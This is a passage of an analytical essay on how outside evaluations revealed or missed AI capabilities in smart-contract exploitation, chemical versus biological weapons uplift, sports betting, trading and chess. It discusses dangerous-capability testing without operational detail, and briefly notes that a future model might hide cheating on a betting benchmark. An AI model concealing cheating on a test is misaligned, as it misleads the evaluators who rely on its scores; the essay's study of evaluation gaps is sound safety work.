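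Training on older thefts seems to explain little of the gap. The newer Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on thefts from before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones, which Huang and colleagues say postdate every tested model's training data. Being told where the flaw is can't fully explain the gap either, because Opus 4.6 found most of Peng and colleagues' flaws unaided in the separate detection test. Some of the gap probably comes from the tools, and some may come from the same unknown problem that lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score when Peng and colleagues repeated EVMbench. Running both set-ups on the same thefts would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

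For a capability estimate, the higher results should carry more weight, because a competent attacker would make several attempts and build good tools. Peng and colleagues' result better indicates what someone gets from running a standard agent on a contract once. It also supports their conclusion that companies shouldn't replace human auditors with a single AI scan. Peng did the work as an intern at BlockSec, a security firm that also employs Zhou, and OpenZeppelin sells audits too, so the critics have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The AI companies and Paradigm have interests in the opposite direction.

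### Growth or late measurement

The studies that ran old and new models in the same set-up point mainly to growth in ability, rather than to ability that earlier tests had missed. Xiao and colleagues ran models released over about a year on the same contracts. The early models took around $5,000 from the recent cases, while the later ones took millions. Huang and colleagues measured 17.5% for GPT-5.2, 43.3% for GPT-5.4 and 43.7% for GPT-5.5. A test in late 2024 would have found little, so the lack of one probably did little harm.

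By mid-2025, late or weak measurement mattered more. Letting o3-pro see its errors and try again raised its success rate by 40 percentage points. Scores on EVMbench rose by about as much in the six months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, though the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. Someone who asked a model only once for a working attack in the summer of 2025 would have missed most of what it could do.

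Researchers had been testing models on other kinds of hacking since at least 2024, so they were late to test them on smart contracts. But models may have had substantial ability in this area for only a few months before anyone measured it. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Gervais and Zhou published their results in July.

It is less clear why the models improved. If developers gave them no practice with contracts, the improvement came from transfer and is a strong example of the second premise. Xiao and colleagues credit general skills such as using tools, recovering from errors and carrying out long tasks. But they did not compare models trained with and without contracts, and OpenAI's announcement of EVMbench does not say whether GPT-5.3-Codex had practised on similar tasks. A test that rewards every successful theft would also be excellent for training. As more developers train on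 such tests, later scores will become weaker evidence of transfer.

Outsiders were only partly responsible for revealing the ability. Gervais and Zhou published first, without an AI company as a partner, but Anthropic helped run the project that produced SCONE-bench, and OpenAI built EVMbench with Paradigm. Xiao and colleagues chose contracts because they could put a price on each flaw, which is hard to do for most software. That is an ordinary research reason for entering a domain, and whatever stigma existed did not keep Anthropic out for long. Outsiders also produced the lowest result, the 110 failures, so their tests did not always raise the estimate.

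### What other hacking tests predicted

A separate test of attacks on smart contracts would have added little if general hacking tests had already shown how good models were at them. Cheng and colleagues reported Mythos Preview's results on two such general tests alongside SCONE-bench. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case in the standard set-up. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

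Mythos Preview came first on all three tests, so the general tests would have predicted which model was best at attacking contracts. They would have been a poor guide to how well the other models did. Opus 4.6 exploited under 2% of the flaws in ExploitGym but scored 37.4% on Huang and colleagues' contracts. The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so this does not prove that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at attacking contracts. But a forecaster who inferred from its weakness at attacking browsers and kernels that contracts were safe would have been badly wrong.

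The tasks also differ in kind. *Beyond Detection* (2026) explains that most research on generating exploits automatically has dealt with memory errors in C and C++ programs. An attack on a contract is a sequence of transactions that exploits the contract's own rules. Xiao and colleagues argue that both draw on the same core skills, such as following a program's logic and checking its limits. That would explain why models that are better at hacking are also better at attacking contracts, though their level of skill could still differ widely between the two.

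Even within smart contracts, results on one task don't predict results on another very well. In Huang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 at detecting flaws (37.2% against 37.5%) but scored less than half as high at exploiting them. Peng and colleagues found similar changes in ranking between detection and exploitation. A developer that tested only detection could therefore misjudge how dangerous its model was.

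General hacking scores have since risen further. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Four months earlier, Mythos Preview was the only model to do well on it. The contract scores from Huang and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues are for models released before GPT-6 Astra, so they would probably underestimate what it can do.

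## Chemical weapons: judging one domain by tests in another

A computer can check whether an attack on a smart contract works, but not whether a plan to make a chemical weapon would. To find out whether a model could help someone make one, testers have to use exam questions, written plans and the judgement of specialists. Developers have often tested biology instead and assumed that chemistry is no worse.

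This is a proxy evaluation, meaning a test in one domain that people use to judge a model's ability in another. General hacking tests, for instance, had mixed success as a proxy for the ability to attack smart contracts.

### When a proxy is sound

A proxy works when the same bottlenecks limit models in both domains and when ability in both rises together as models improve.

Suppose a biological task and a chemical task each require a model to find the right literature, organise a long project and exercise specialist judgement, and the model fails if any one of these goes wrong. Its chance of success is then the product of its success rates on the three skills. An existing model finds the literature 90% of the time and manages each of the other two 60% of the time, so it succeeds at each task about 32% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6). The developer tests only biology and will add safeguards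 when the score passes 50%.

| Model | What improved | Biological task | Chemical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | | 32% | 32% |
| Successor A | Literature to 95%, organisation to 90% | 51% | 51% |
| Successor B | Chemical judgement to 95% | 32% | 51% |
| Successor C | Biological judgement to 95% | 51% | 32% |

The biology test is right about successor A because the improvement came in skills that both tasks use. It misses successor B completely. With successor C, it causes a false alarm about chemistry, which denies some chemists access to a useful tool but does no other harm.

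A model may also already be better at chemistry than at biology. If so, equal progress in both will take it past the threshold in chemistry first, so the tester needs to have measured both at least once. The biology test also needs to be hard enough that scores can still rise. Once every new model scores about the same near the maximum, the test can't detect progress in either domain.

A developer that only wants to rule out danger can use biology tests as a rough proxy for chemistry tests, provided that models reach the danger threshold in biology first. But reaching that threshold then has to trigger protections against chemical misuse as well as biological misuse.

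### Anthropic's chemical tests

For Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic relied on the British and American government institutes instead of running its own chemistry tests. It did not report their findings, but it applied some safeguards against chemical misuse.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, a formal partner of Anthropic since February 2024, measures nuclear ability directly rather than by proxy, and Anthropic uses the results to design safeguards. The institutes may have measured chemistry ability just as directly, but readers of Anthropic's account could not tell whether they had.

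Anthropic has since added chemical tests, all of which depend on human judgement.

| Model | Who judged its chemical ability | Automated chemical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Government institutes | None by Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Two experts | None |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | An expert panel, plus a trial with ten chemists | None |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Three experts | None |

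Two experts with long experience in chemical weapons defence examined Mythos Preview, compared with more than a dozen people for biology. Anthropic reports that the chemists' findings "mirror those of our biology red teamers", the specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The biologists had found it excellent at summarising literature but overconfident and too fond of complicated plans. If the chemists met the same problems, that is modest evidence that the two fields share bottlenecks.

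However, Anthropic's rules gave the two chemists little influence. The rules distinguish two danger levels, one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Expert ratings would count as a signal of the higher level only if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the highest rating for uplift. The two chemists could not have met that minimum on their own.

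The definition of the higher level also favoured biology. In April it required weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Hardly any chemical attack could do that, so a model might have become very good at designing new chemical weapons without reaching the higher level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. Under the September wording, a model crosses it if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the possible harm need only be catastrophic. A chemical weapon could plausibly qualify.

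### Chemistry rated above biology

The tests of Mythos 5 allow the most direct comparison of the two domains. Chemical weapons specialists rated the model's help at or near specialist level, higher than the biologists' median rating. In a separate trial, Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and three others only the internet. They worked independently on a scenario involving a novel chemical agent. Outside experts graded the results and judged most of the help to be moderate. Anthropic describes the advantage over the internet-only group as significant.

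If "significant" has its statistical meaning, the two groups' scores must have barely overlapped. There are 21 ways to pair a chemist who had the model with one who did not. For a standard two-sided rank test to be significant at the 5% level, the chemist with the model must score higher in at least 20 of those pairs, assuming no ties. But Anthropic may have meant only that the advantage was large, and it did not publish the individual scores.

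The ratings suggest, but do not establish, that users of the proxy may be wrong to assume chemistry lags behind biology. For Mythos Preview, the biologists considered events much worse than COVID-19, while the chemists considered attacks with more than 3,000 casualties. If Anthropic kept that difference for Mythos 5, the chemists had easier scenarios, and a model could earn a higher rating in chemistry than in biology without being any better at chemistry.

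The biologists and chemists found mostly the same weaknesses. Mythos 5 gave different estimates when asked the same thing twice, lost track of constraints in long sessions, made mistakes about quantities, and had few ideas beyond the published literature. But the chemists also found that it could not correctly produce or check molecular notation, the strings of symbols that represent a compound's structure. A virology test would not have revealed this, so a developer that relied on one could have overrated the model's chemistry in that respect.

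With Mythos 5.1, one chemist's rating could determine whether chemistry looks clearly more dangerous than biology or about the same. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The chemists' median was 3 and their mean was 2, while the biologists' median was 2.

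This wide disagreement is unsurprising, because the result depends on what each expert asks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more helpful to users who had more expertise and were better at eliciting its capabilities. A low rating may mean the model was weak in that expert's specialty, or the expert was poor at using it. A larger panel would help distinguish these explanations, as would having a second person try each expert's scenario.

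In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher level either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but asked what score would have changed the company's mind and doubted that its methods would catch a decisive improvement in advance. The quoted results come from exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths. In each, at least 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Neither exercise involved planning a chemical weapon, so the results add little to what the three experts said about Mythos 5.1.

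### One alarm for two kinds of weapon

According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a 2026 essay on a website about open-source intelligence, OpenAI also groups biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests to decide whether a model has reached either of the category's two danger levels. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single threshold for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

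Judging chemical and biological weapons together can protect people from whichever domain is tested less well. Anthropic is not confident that Mythos 5.1 has reached the lower danger level, but treats it as if it had for both. OpenAI has taken the same precaution with its leading models since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. At this level, failing to detect a rise in chemical ability would not delay precautions, because the companies already act as if the models had crossed the threshold. Testing could still miss chemical ability that reaches the higher level, which neither Mythos 5.1 nor its successor has triggered.

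Protections differ more between chemistry and biology than the verdicts do. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored for chemical risks and blocked high-priority weapons content that has no legitimate use. It added restrictions on advanced biology research when it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and applied the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Much worrying chemistry also has ordinary uses, such as making medicines or pesticides, and the added restrictions don't target it. There may be good reasons for this, since blocking ordinary chemistry would inconvenience many people. But as a result, alarm about biology has mostly led to more protection in biology.

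### The case against the proxy

*Mind the Chemical Gap* accepts that testers had a defensible reason to start with biology. Its objection is that a model's chemical ability can rise without setting off an alarm designed for biology, as with successor B. It also notes that chemical weapons differ from biological ones in their ingredients, supply chains and signs of production. These differences matter a great deal to an inspector looking for a secret programme, but less for a capability estimate, which depends on whether the two domains are difficult for the model in different ways.

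A chemist who works on AI evaluation has argued this point better. In chemistry, the danger depends on the compound, the reaction, the conditions, the quantity and the intended use, and changing any one can change the risk completely. A model that knows a compound is toxic may be no help in planning its production, working out why a reaction failed or moving from a laboratory quantity to a larger one. A test built around a list of dangerous substances, as a biological test might be built around a list of pathogens, would measure only whether the model knows which substances are dangerous. Biologists may not notice this gap if they write most of the tests.

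The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Its biological attacks failed, but it produced the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The group got much further with chemical weapons even though both efforts drew on the same money and many of the same people, which suggests that people face different bottlenecks in the two domains. A model's bottlenecks could be more alike because it never handles the material, but somebody who uses the model still has to.

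The essay is less reliable about the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. It presents the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group of scientific advisers, as the first official acknowledgement that using biology as a stand-in has drawbacks. But it attributes the sentence describing chemical risks as undertested to independent commentary on the report, and its notes date that commentary to November 2025. CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026. The commentary cannot be about a report that came out months later, so the essay gives no good evidence that the OPCW made this criticism.

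The working group appears to have been mainly interested in other subjects. The OPCW (2026) lists risks and indicators of misuse as one of five topics in its slides on the report, alongside AI's capabilities and limits, opportunities for the organisation, tools it could use, and responsible governance. The group's four subgroups covered predicting and producing chemicals, managing data, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training. The first could well have discussed what AI models can do, but none was asked to judge how AI companies test them.

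Chemistry has also been tested more than the essay's title implies. The essay lists several public benchmarks, including the chemistry part of WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 prompts about the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals. One 2025 risk framework sets a separate chemical threshold at 43.3%, the score of human experts on WMDP's chemistry questions, so a separate threshold is evidently possible and takes little effort. But a model that beats experts at multiple-choice questions may still be unable to help with a long project, so a threshold like this is more useful for deciding when to test further than for judging how dangerous a model is.

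The essay criticizes these benchmarks mainly because none measures whether a model could help an analyst detect a chemical weapons programme from public records and satellite images. Such a test would be useful and would need no dangerous details. However, it would measure the model's usefulness to defenders and would not show how much the model could help an attacker.

### Does biology deserve priority?

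The usual reply is that a pandemic could do far more harm than a chemical attack. A pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much someone releases. A developer that can run only one thorough set of tests should probably test biology.

This is a good argument for spending more on biology, but it does not show that biology results are evidence of what a model can do in chemistry. A developer that has given chemistry a lower priority can say so, as Anthropic did in 2025, and leave the chemical estimate blank.

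The argument also gets weaker as biological tests accumulate. Anthropic ran five automated biological tests on Mythos 5.1 and was planning to retire one because its results no longer seemed meaningful. It would probably learn less from a sixth than from a first automated chemistry test, even if chemical attacks matter less. The quantity produced limits a chemical attack, so help with producing more could considerably increase the harm. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 found, reassuringly, that its advice on this still needed trained people to carry it out, which no virology test would have shown.

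### An outside look at the evidence

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably had not reached the higher danger level. They were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, because it rested on the subjective ratings of a few people, only three of whom had assessed chemistry. They recommended more experts and new automated tests, partly because expert panels may be too slow for future models.

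The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one biological test, which asked the model to design RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, and the model had a budget of one million tokens, about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. If they are right, estimates of the model's ability may be too low even in biology, the better-tested domain, and anyone who used them as a proxy for chemistry would carry the error over.

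Their strongest criticism was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, although it had given outsiders a similar version to test for other dangers. They cited biosecurity non-profit SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of what could be done. An outside assessor would see the unpublished data behind the company's decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

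That would be a real improvement, since the published ratings leave many questions unanswered. But SecureBio is an imperfect choice for chemistry because it specialises in biology. It also helped to build several of the tests that Anthropic uses, so it may share their blind spots. The reviewers worked only from public evidence, so their agreement shows that Anthropic's conclusion follows reasonably well from what it published, but is not an independent measurement of the model.

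### What outside tests found in biology

Chemistry lacks the kind of outside testing that biology has had, where several types of test have produced conflicting results. The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in 2025. Its 322 questions combine text and images and cover practical problems in virology laboratories. In its hardest form, the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

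Developers adopted the test quickly, and Anthropic found that even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was released before the test, beat the experts' average. This fits the fourth premise, because a late outside test revealed an ability the model already had. But developers were testing biology more than any other domain, so stigma can't explain why the test came so late.

The test now has limited use as a proxy for any capability. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 56% and 59%, although Anthropic considered the later models more capable overall. If chemical ability had grown between April and September 2026, this test would not have shown it.

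Exam scores also don't show whether a model helps people who lack training. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and set them problems from eight groups of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet in three of the four task groups with expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

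The laboratory trial with 153 participants, which CSIS contrasted with a study of written protocols, had a different result. Between June and August 2025, novices attempted practical tasks that together resemble a standard virology workflow. The organisers randomly assigned them to use AI models or only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered.

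The individual tasks are more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, and a combined analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. These results are consistent with moderate help but hard to reconcile with the fourfold advantage that novices had on a computer. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

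A developer that uses written biology tests to judge practical chemistry therefore assumes both that written results predict laboratory ability and that results in biology carry over to chemistry. The first assumption could easily make the model look more dangerous than it is, while the second could make it look either more or less dangerous.

### Has anyone found a surprise in chemistry?

The closest case to a surprise predates ChatGPT. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a test by a small American company that used AI to design medicines. Its staff had spent years predicting toxicity in order to avoid it, but they had not thought about misuse until a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak at a conference about new technologies and weapons. The invitation led them to check, and in less than six hours their software proposed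 about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents.

This case nearly fits the claim, since the ability was already there, its owners had overlooked it and an outsider's request exposed it. But the staff had overlooked it through inattention, not because they were avoiding an embarrassing subject, and there was no published low estimate to overturn. They also didn't make any of the molecules. Predictions like these can be wrong, and designing a toxic molecule is usually much easier than producing and using it. The software was also a specialised tool, so the case is weak evidence of what a general-purpose language model could do.

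The clearest outside result for language models is in ordinary chemistry. Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested models on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions, and found that the best models outscored the best human chemists in their study on average. The models still failed at some basic tasks and were often confident when wrong. Jin and colleagues also asked about chemical weapons, but mainly to separate what models know from what they refuse to answer.

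Nobody appears to have published an outside test in which a model proved far better at work relevant to chemical weapons than its developer had believed. So far, the evidence from chemistry shows only a gap in testing. Developers tested it late and lightly, and the reason they gave was priority rather than embarrassment. Anthropic's own experts have rated its models at least as highly in chemistry as in biology, which is a reason to distrust biology tests as a proxy for chemistry, but those ratings come from a handful of people with different scenarios in mind. An outside test might find more ability than Anthropic reported, or it might equally confirm the third chemist's zero.

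## Gambling and games: cases that test the claim from the other side

Outside tests have mostly raised estimates of what models can do in smart-contract hacking and mostly lowered them in betting and trading. The low scores in betting and trading count against the claim only if developers avoid gambling.

### Do developers avoid gambling?

There is little evidence that AI companies avoid testing their models on gambling. Anthropic said in writing that it ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4, and Yukseloglu had at least tried to interest AI companies in crypto, but nobody seems to have given comparable testimony about gambling. A ban on gambling in a company's terms of use wouldn't prove avoidance either, because the company could still run its own tests.

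The best public evidence, however, suggests that Google DeepMind is not embarrassed by gambling. In February 2026 it and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, added poker to Game Arena, a public series of contests between language models. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) presents poker as a test of how models handle risk and uncertainty. Chrome Unboxed reported that Google DeepMind promoted the contest with a three-day livestream featuring the poker professionals Liv Boeree and Doug Polk.

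Poker may be an unusually respectable form of gambling, since computer scientists have long used it to study decisions under incomplete information. Betting against bookmakers could still carry some stigma. The main tests of sports betting and trading came from small companies rather than leading developers. Stigma could explain this, but so could a lack of interest, so the first premise remains unproven for gambling.

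### Poker between language models

Game Arena uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that every model plays every other model many times to make the rankings statistically robust. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* has 17 leading models play 20,000 hands at ten-player tables, partly to test whether models trained on language can transfer their skills to a strategic game.

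*AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, summarises an earlier contest with far fewer hands. Nine models started with $100,000 each and played 3,799 hands of hold'em over a week on PokerBattle.ai. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641, and Meta's Llama 4 lost everything. Llama 4 probably played badly, but o3's lead over Sonnet 4.5 was about 80 cents a hand, which is weak evidence that o3 was the better player.

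A contest among models also gives only their relative strength, because the best of nine poor players will still win money. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead matches each entrant against a specialised program that plays better than any human. To reduce the effect of luck, it estimates how much of each result came from the cards and subtracts that amount. The program beat the previous standard opponent by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 4.1 (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). That advantage is very large, but even after the correction for luck, the uncertainty is about a fifth of it.

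### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the London start-up General Reasoning, tested betting in much more detail by having language models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model had match records since 1993, player statistics since 2008 and real bookmakers' odds. It wrote its own prediction software, placed its bets and received new data after each day of matches. It had to place at least one bet per match day, which could be as small as a penny.

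The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so someone betting without skill would lose about 5% of the money staked. Each model played the season five times. Grady and colleagues also tested two people, who each had a week to build a prediction model, and Dixon–Coles, a well-known statistical method from the 1990s.

| Bettor | Average return | Best and worst run | Average bets |
|---|---|---|---|
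| Person with two years of football modelling | +5.1% | One run | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | One run | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1%, −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5%, −44.7% | 202 |
| Dixon–Coles | −15.4% | One run | 249 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3%, −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7%, −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7%, −100% | 178 |

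Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

Many of the failures had little to do with football. In 13 runs the model misused the betting tools, and in eight it declared the season over while matches remained. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets but never used it, then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Other failures came from poor statistical judgement. In 22 runs the model had no general method for newly promoted teams such as Luton, which had not played in the top division since 1992 and so had no Premier League record to learn from.

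Memorized results could have inflated the scores, because the season ended before the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.4, for example, recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0. Grady and colleagues told the models to follow explicit rules instead of intuition and said they would be banned from betting if they didn't. The researchers saw no sign of cheating in the transcripts but concede that a future model might hide it.

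Weak elicitation could have made the scores too low. Giving Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers or a different scaffold did not improve its results. But when Grady and colleagues showed it the 52-point marking scheme they had developed with professional betting modellers, its average loss shrank from 11.2% to 0.7%. Only three runs used the scheme, which described much of what a good strategy contains. Still, the result suggests that the main scores understate what Opus 4.6 could do with expert guidance. Grady and colleagues did not try teams of models working together, partly because a single run with a model like GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000.

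The comparison with people is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Only two people took part, and one of them also lost money, yet Grady and colleagues conclude that models are "systematically underperforming humans". They also write that Dixon–Coles beat every AI model, although it ranks behind GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in their own figures. General Reasoning has some interest in models doing poorly, since it offers KellyBench as a training environment as well as a test.

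Press coverage lowered expectations further. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) singled out xAI's Grok in its headline. In two of its three runs, Grok got stuck in a loop and stopped before the season ended, and in the third it went bankrupt. It failed mostly at finishing a long task, and Grady and colleagues later dropped it from their main results because it couldn't reliably complete the season.

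### How many bets it takes to see an edge

Suppose a bettor makes even-money bets of £1 and wins 51% of them. The average profit is 2p per bet, an edge of 2%. The result of a single bet has a standard deviation of about £1, so after *n* bets the expected profit is 0.02*n* and the standard deviation is √*n*. To distinguish the edge from luck at the usual 5% significance level, the profit has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations:

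0.02*n* ≥ 1.96√*n*, so *n* ≥ (1.96 / 0.02)² = 9,604

Even after 9,604 bets, a bettor with this edge would pass the test only about half the time, and would need about 19,600 bets to pass it 80% of the time. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per season, so it would need about 170 seasons to place that many.

Over a single season of 115 bets, the skilled bettor would lose money about 42% of the time. A bettor with no skill, facing KellyBench's 5.3% margin on evenly matched outcomes, would make a profit nearly 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each made a profit in one run out of five, which is about what an unskilled bettor could expect. Repeating the same season only partly reduces the effect of luck, because all the runs depend on the same match results. The human modeller's 5.1% profit is just as uncertain, since the modeller's own probabilities gave the 39 bets a 38% chance of losing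 money overall.

Comparing the models' probabilities with the bookmakers' is a less noisy way to measure their forecasting skill than comparing profits and losses. On the bets they placed, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 assigned the actual outcomes probabilities about 1.6% lower than the bookmakers did, on a geometric average. Kimi K2.5's were nearly 8% lower. The two best models were therefore only slightly worse than the bookmakers at prediction, and reckless stakes contributed a lot to the enormous losses further down the table. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and switched to penny bets, which was probably its best option.

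Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, and these scores may not hold for them.

### Trading with real money

The research company Nof1 ran a live test called Alpha Arena, in which six models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a language model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance". The first season ended on 3 November 2025, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

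| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Each model traded one account over a single stretch of the market, so the ranking is poor evidence of which one trades best. Qwen3 Max might have had a better strategy, or it might have taken risks that happened to pay off. The heavy losses of the other four are more informative, but only about models trading with little help.

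Nof1 later began another season with $320,000 and added American shares. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day with an average profit of just over $500, though a one-day lead is almost no evidence of trading ability.

Betting and trading differ from attacking a smart contract because they require beating prices that already reflect what other people know. A contract's code does not improve just because more people are attacking other contracts. A model could become much better at analysing football and still lose money if the bookmakers improved as fast. Losses therefore show that a model lacks an advantage over the market, but not how good it is at other gambling tasks, such as working out the odds of an unfamiliar casino game.

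### What forecasting tests would have predicted

Forecasting world events requires many of the same skills as betting but carries no stigma. Companies and researchers routinely test AI models on it in public, which makes it a natural proxy for betting.

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

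The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. A casual user's forecasting bot may therefore be much worse than the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from its own benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction.) *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. It adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but concedes that its sample is small.

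KellyBench appeared in April 2026, and every model in it lost money betting on football, even though the best bots were already close to the professionals on Metaculus. Forecasting contests compare models with people, while a bettor has to beat the bookmaker's odds. A model that copied those odds would make excellent forecasts but lose, on average, about 5% of every stake.

*The copier line* makes the same distinction for ForecastBench, where some questions come with a market price. It finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A reader who knew this would have expected the models to lose to the bookmakers too. Forecasting tests were therefore a reasonable guide to betting, as long as one compared the models with the market and not with people.

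Even a forecaster who beats the market can lose money by betting too much. The Kelly criterion, after which KellyBench is named, gives the share of a bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Here *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per pound staked. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, *r* = 1 and the best stake is 2% of the bankroll. No ordinary forecasting score would detect the mistake of staking too much. If the bettor stakes 10% each time and wins exactly 51 of 100 bets, the bankroll shrinks by about 26%, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves less than the original amount.

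Some evidence suggests that AI systems can make money by betting. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), founders of forecasting companies say their systems have made large profits on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. If that is true, these systems may have done better than the ones in KellyBench because of better elicitation, newer models or easier markets. But the founders are advertising their own products, and companies whose systems lost money have less reason to talk. Audited trading records covering thousands of bets would be much better evidence.

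### An older surprise without stigma

In September 2023, people outside OpenAI discovered that its newly released model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess, a skill that nobody had been embarrassed to look for. The model continued text instead of holding a conversation. Given the written record of a game, it could supply the next move well enough to play at a rating of about 1800, better than roughly 79% of players on the chess site Lichess. It beat a chess program set to a rating of 1700 and lost respectably to one set to 2000.

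The discovery that a GPT model could play chess well was a surprise at the time. A user who publicised it had earlier reported that GPT models could not play chess, after GPT-4 lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, wrote that until that week, only models designed explicitly for games could play chess well.

Chess has no stigma, and people had tested chat models on it, found them weak and assumed that other versions were weak too. Outsiders discovered the new model's skill within days of its release, so the skill that went unnoticed for longer was probably that of the chat models. In November 2024 an experimenter greatly improved the play of OpenAI's chat models by showing them three examples and having them repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

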